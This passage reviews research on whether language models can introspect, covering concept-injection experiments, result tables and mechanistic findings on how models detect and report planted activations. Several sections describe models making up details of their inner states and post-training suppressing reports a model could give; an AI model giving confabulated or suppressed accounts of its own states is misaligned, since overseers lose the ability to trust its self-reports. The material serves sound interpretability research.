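If the old activations were (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and the pattern were (0.3, 0.1, −0.4), adding the pattern at a strength of 2 would give (1.1, −0.8, −0.6). Real models have thousands of numbers at each position in the text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it was writing about bread for no reason.

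The patterns did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey also considered whether the model might claim to detect a thought only because doing so let it talk about a concept such as bread. He told the model that it could name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded 18% of the time.

But most trials failed. With a weak injection, the model usually noticed nothing, and with a strong one it often rambled about the concept or produced nonsense. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". When it did detect and name the concept, it often also described how the thought felt. Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details, because the experiment can confirm only the detection and the name.

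In another experiment, Lindsey wrote part of the model's reply himself, so that it appeared to have said "bread" where the word made no sense. The model called this an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended, much as people defend a photograph they didn't choose. Its answers can't have depended on the text alone, because the text was the same in both cases.

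### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes similar tests on models that can also process images. Several models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept.

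| Model | Injections detected | Concepts named correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with images | 61% | 3.3% | None |

Lederman and Mahowald's figures exclude incoherent answers and are for the best-performing layers. In Qwen3-235B, the best layers for detecting and naming differ.

Of Qwen3-235B's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had detected part of the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, as when someone searching for a word comes up with a similar one.

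Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. In their view, it guesses correctly mainly because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread". In one test, they made the model appear to say the concept word before they asked the question. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but the rate of detection by at most 11.4.

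They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The comparison fits the wrong guesses well, because a model that says "apple" is filling a gap with a readily available answer, like a student who says he chose Tide because it is the best-known detergent. But the models also detected that something was odd, which Nisbett and Wilson's participants usually did not.

Some evidence suggests that certain models detect more than the presence of something unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers injected "love" into a Qwen model, its predictions favoured love about eight times as often as when they injected something else. Injecting "bread" or "cats" had little or no such effect. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising anything.

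*Did I See It or Think It?* tests this objection by comparing how often a model names the concept when asked about its thoughts with how often the injection alone makes it produce the word. Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked. It detected and correctly named the concept, without claiming to see it in the image, in 34.7% of trials, and gave three false alarms in 972. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept less often when asked than under the injection alone. Lederman and Mahowald's account therefore seems right for some models but not all.

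### Whether the model can tell an injection from a strange prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, only an injection could make the model's state unusual. A model that reports an injection whenever something seems odd would therefore appear to be monitoring its activations.

One study added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but the researchers leave its activations unchanged. Four open-weight models frequently mistook these trials for ones in which a concept had been injected into their activations, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. The models' reports seem to reflect that something is unusual, but not its cause.

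Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in a strong sense requires a second-order representation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They compare this to a computer program that can both use the values in its memory and obtain descriptions of them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large. The report would be accurate and require no outside information, but nobody would say that the rule understood its own state.

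Their objection counts against the idea that models have an inner monitor like the one Nichols and Stich describe in people, but it matters less for the inferential view. Koriat argues that a person who feels she knows a name may be relying on the familiarity of the question, without inspecting her memory. A model could similarly use a general sign that something is odd, and infer an injection because the experimenter has just mentioned injections.

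Another weakness of Lindsey's yes-or-no question is that injections can bias a model towards answering yes, as sometimes happened in later experiments by Hahami and colleagues. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar bias in Qwen, which in some settings answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes even more often when asked about injected thoughts, so the bias does not fully explain those answers.

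*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided the bias by asking the model where the injection was. The model read ten labelled words while the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. It then had to give the label of that word or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
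|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A general tendency to say yes would not explain how a model chose the right label. Random patterns of the same size did not have the same effect, so the models were not just responding to the amount of disturbance. The results are a best case, because they cover only the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. They also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

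Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is introspection if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't come from the model's output and isn't a direct translation of the change. The dispute is partly about the word "introspection", but the gaslight result matters even under their definition. It suggests that a model may know that its state is odd but be wrong about the cause, much as people can know that they dislike a teacher but be wrong about why.

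Identifying which sentence was altered may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of the language model OLMo 3 to identify which of nine sentences they had altered. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its initial training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network.

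An injection thus leaves an obvious trace, and a model that reports it may be unable to report anything subtler. The early result also shows that a model can have information it cannot report. For a long stretch of training, an outsider could easily read the location from the model's activations, but the model could not report it.

### How the report comes about

Researchers have begun to trace how an internal event in a model leads to a report of it, which they can rarely do with people. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Gemma-3-27B and found that it detects injected concepts in two stages. By default, certain "gate" features make the model answer no when asked whether it detects one. When an injection disturbs the activations, "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond and suppress the gates, so the model can answer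 yes. Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the model, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and naming.

Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on the same set of gates, so the model is not simply responding to a few concepts that happen to resemble "yes".

The default answer seems to come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection roughly 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo to a stage that trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not have this effect.

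Post-training may also teach a model to deny things it could report. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%. False alarms rose from none to 7.3%, far too few to explain the improvement. Lederman and Mahowald found similar evidence in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection had multiplied the likelihood of "yes" relative to "no" by 10 to 1,000, but the later layers suppressed this increase. So a model's denial, like a person's silence in a choice-blindness experiment, is weak evidence that it detected nothing.

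Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. About 3 to 4% of the heads affect whether the model reports an injection. One or two others in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers made these later heads attend to the wrong word, the models usually reported that word.

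These experiments show that an internal change can cause a model to report that change even when nothing in the text reveals it, so the reports meet the definition of observation used for people. However, the models are observing a disturbance that an experimenter planted, and the mechanism could be narrow. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the mechanism has wider uses, because the parts of the model that report planted changes partly overlap with those that report naturally arising signals. The paper does not establish whether models have privileged access to such signals.

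### Which states a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), cited by Zou and colleagues, characterise which internal representations a model can verbalise. Other experiments suggest that models can report some states much more easily than others. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma, concepts that were easier to put into words tended to lie further along the direction that separated detected from undetected injections.

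A state can affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state representing pain into a language model. The state changed what the model did, an outside program could read it at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported pain no more often when asked than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Its success after training does not show that it had been withholding a report before.

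Where information is located in the network may help explain such gaps. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model to choose for fictional characters with random preferences, as in the experiment with Macbeth's condos, but they also tracked the model through training. Early on, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

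Over this period, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the information had to be in those layers before the parts that produce descriptions could use it. They tested this in a smaller model that otherwise reported its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

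Their explanation resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of people, who can report a thought only if it has entered short-term memory. In both cases, information can guide behaviour while it is stored somewhere it can't be reported from. In a model, though, researchers can identify that location and change it.

They also compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that made similar choices but reported inaccurately. The parts of the model that mattered for choosing were more similar to those that mattered for reporting in the accurate models (0.34 on average) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). This makes it less likely that the accurate models learned to choose and to describe their choices separately during training. But a stored preference could influence both the choice and the report without the model observing how it chose, so the result is evidence that the models can access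 a preference, not that they can access their reasoning.

A language model's ability to imitate human self-description makes it harder to judge whether it can detect its own internal states. People also learn from others how to talk about their minds, but a model's training text includes descriptions of experiences it can't have had, such as reading a poem aloud. It can therefore give a convincing account of its thoughts without any access to them. However, an experimenter can repeat a trial exactly, change one internal state and see whether the model's account changes, which isn't possible with a person.

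Researchers have so far used concept injection mainly to test whether models can detect a planted concept, but a similar experiment could test a model's explanation of its own reasoning. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, researchers could suppress its internal estimate of the total and then ask how it reached its answer. If it still described carrying the 1 after its calculation had changed, its explanation would not depend on how it had added the numbers.
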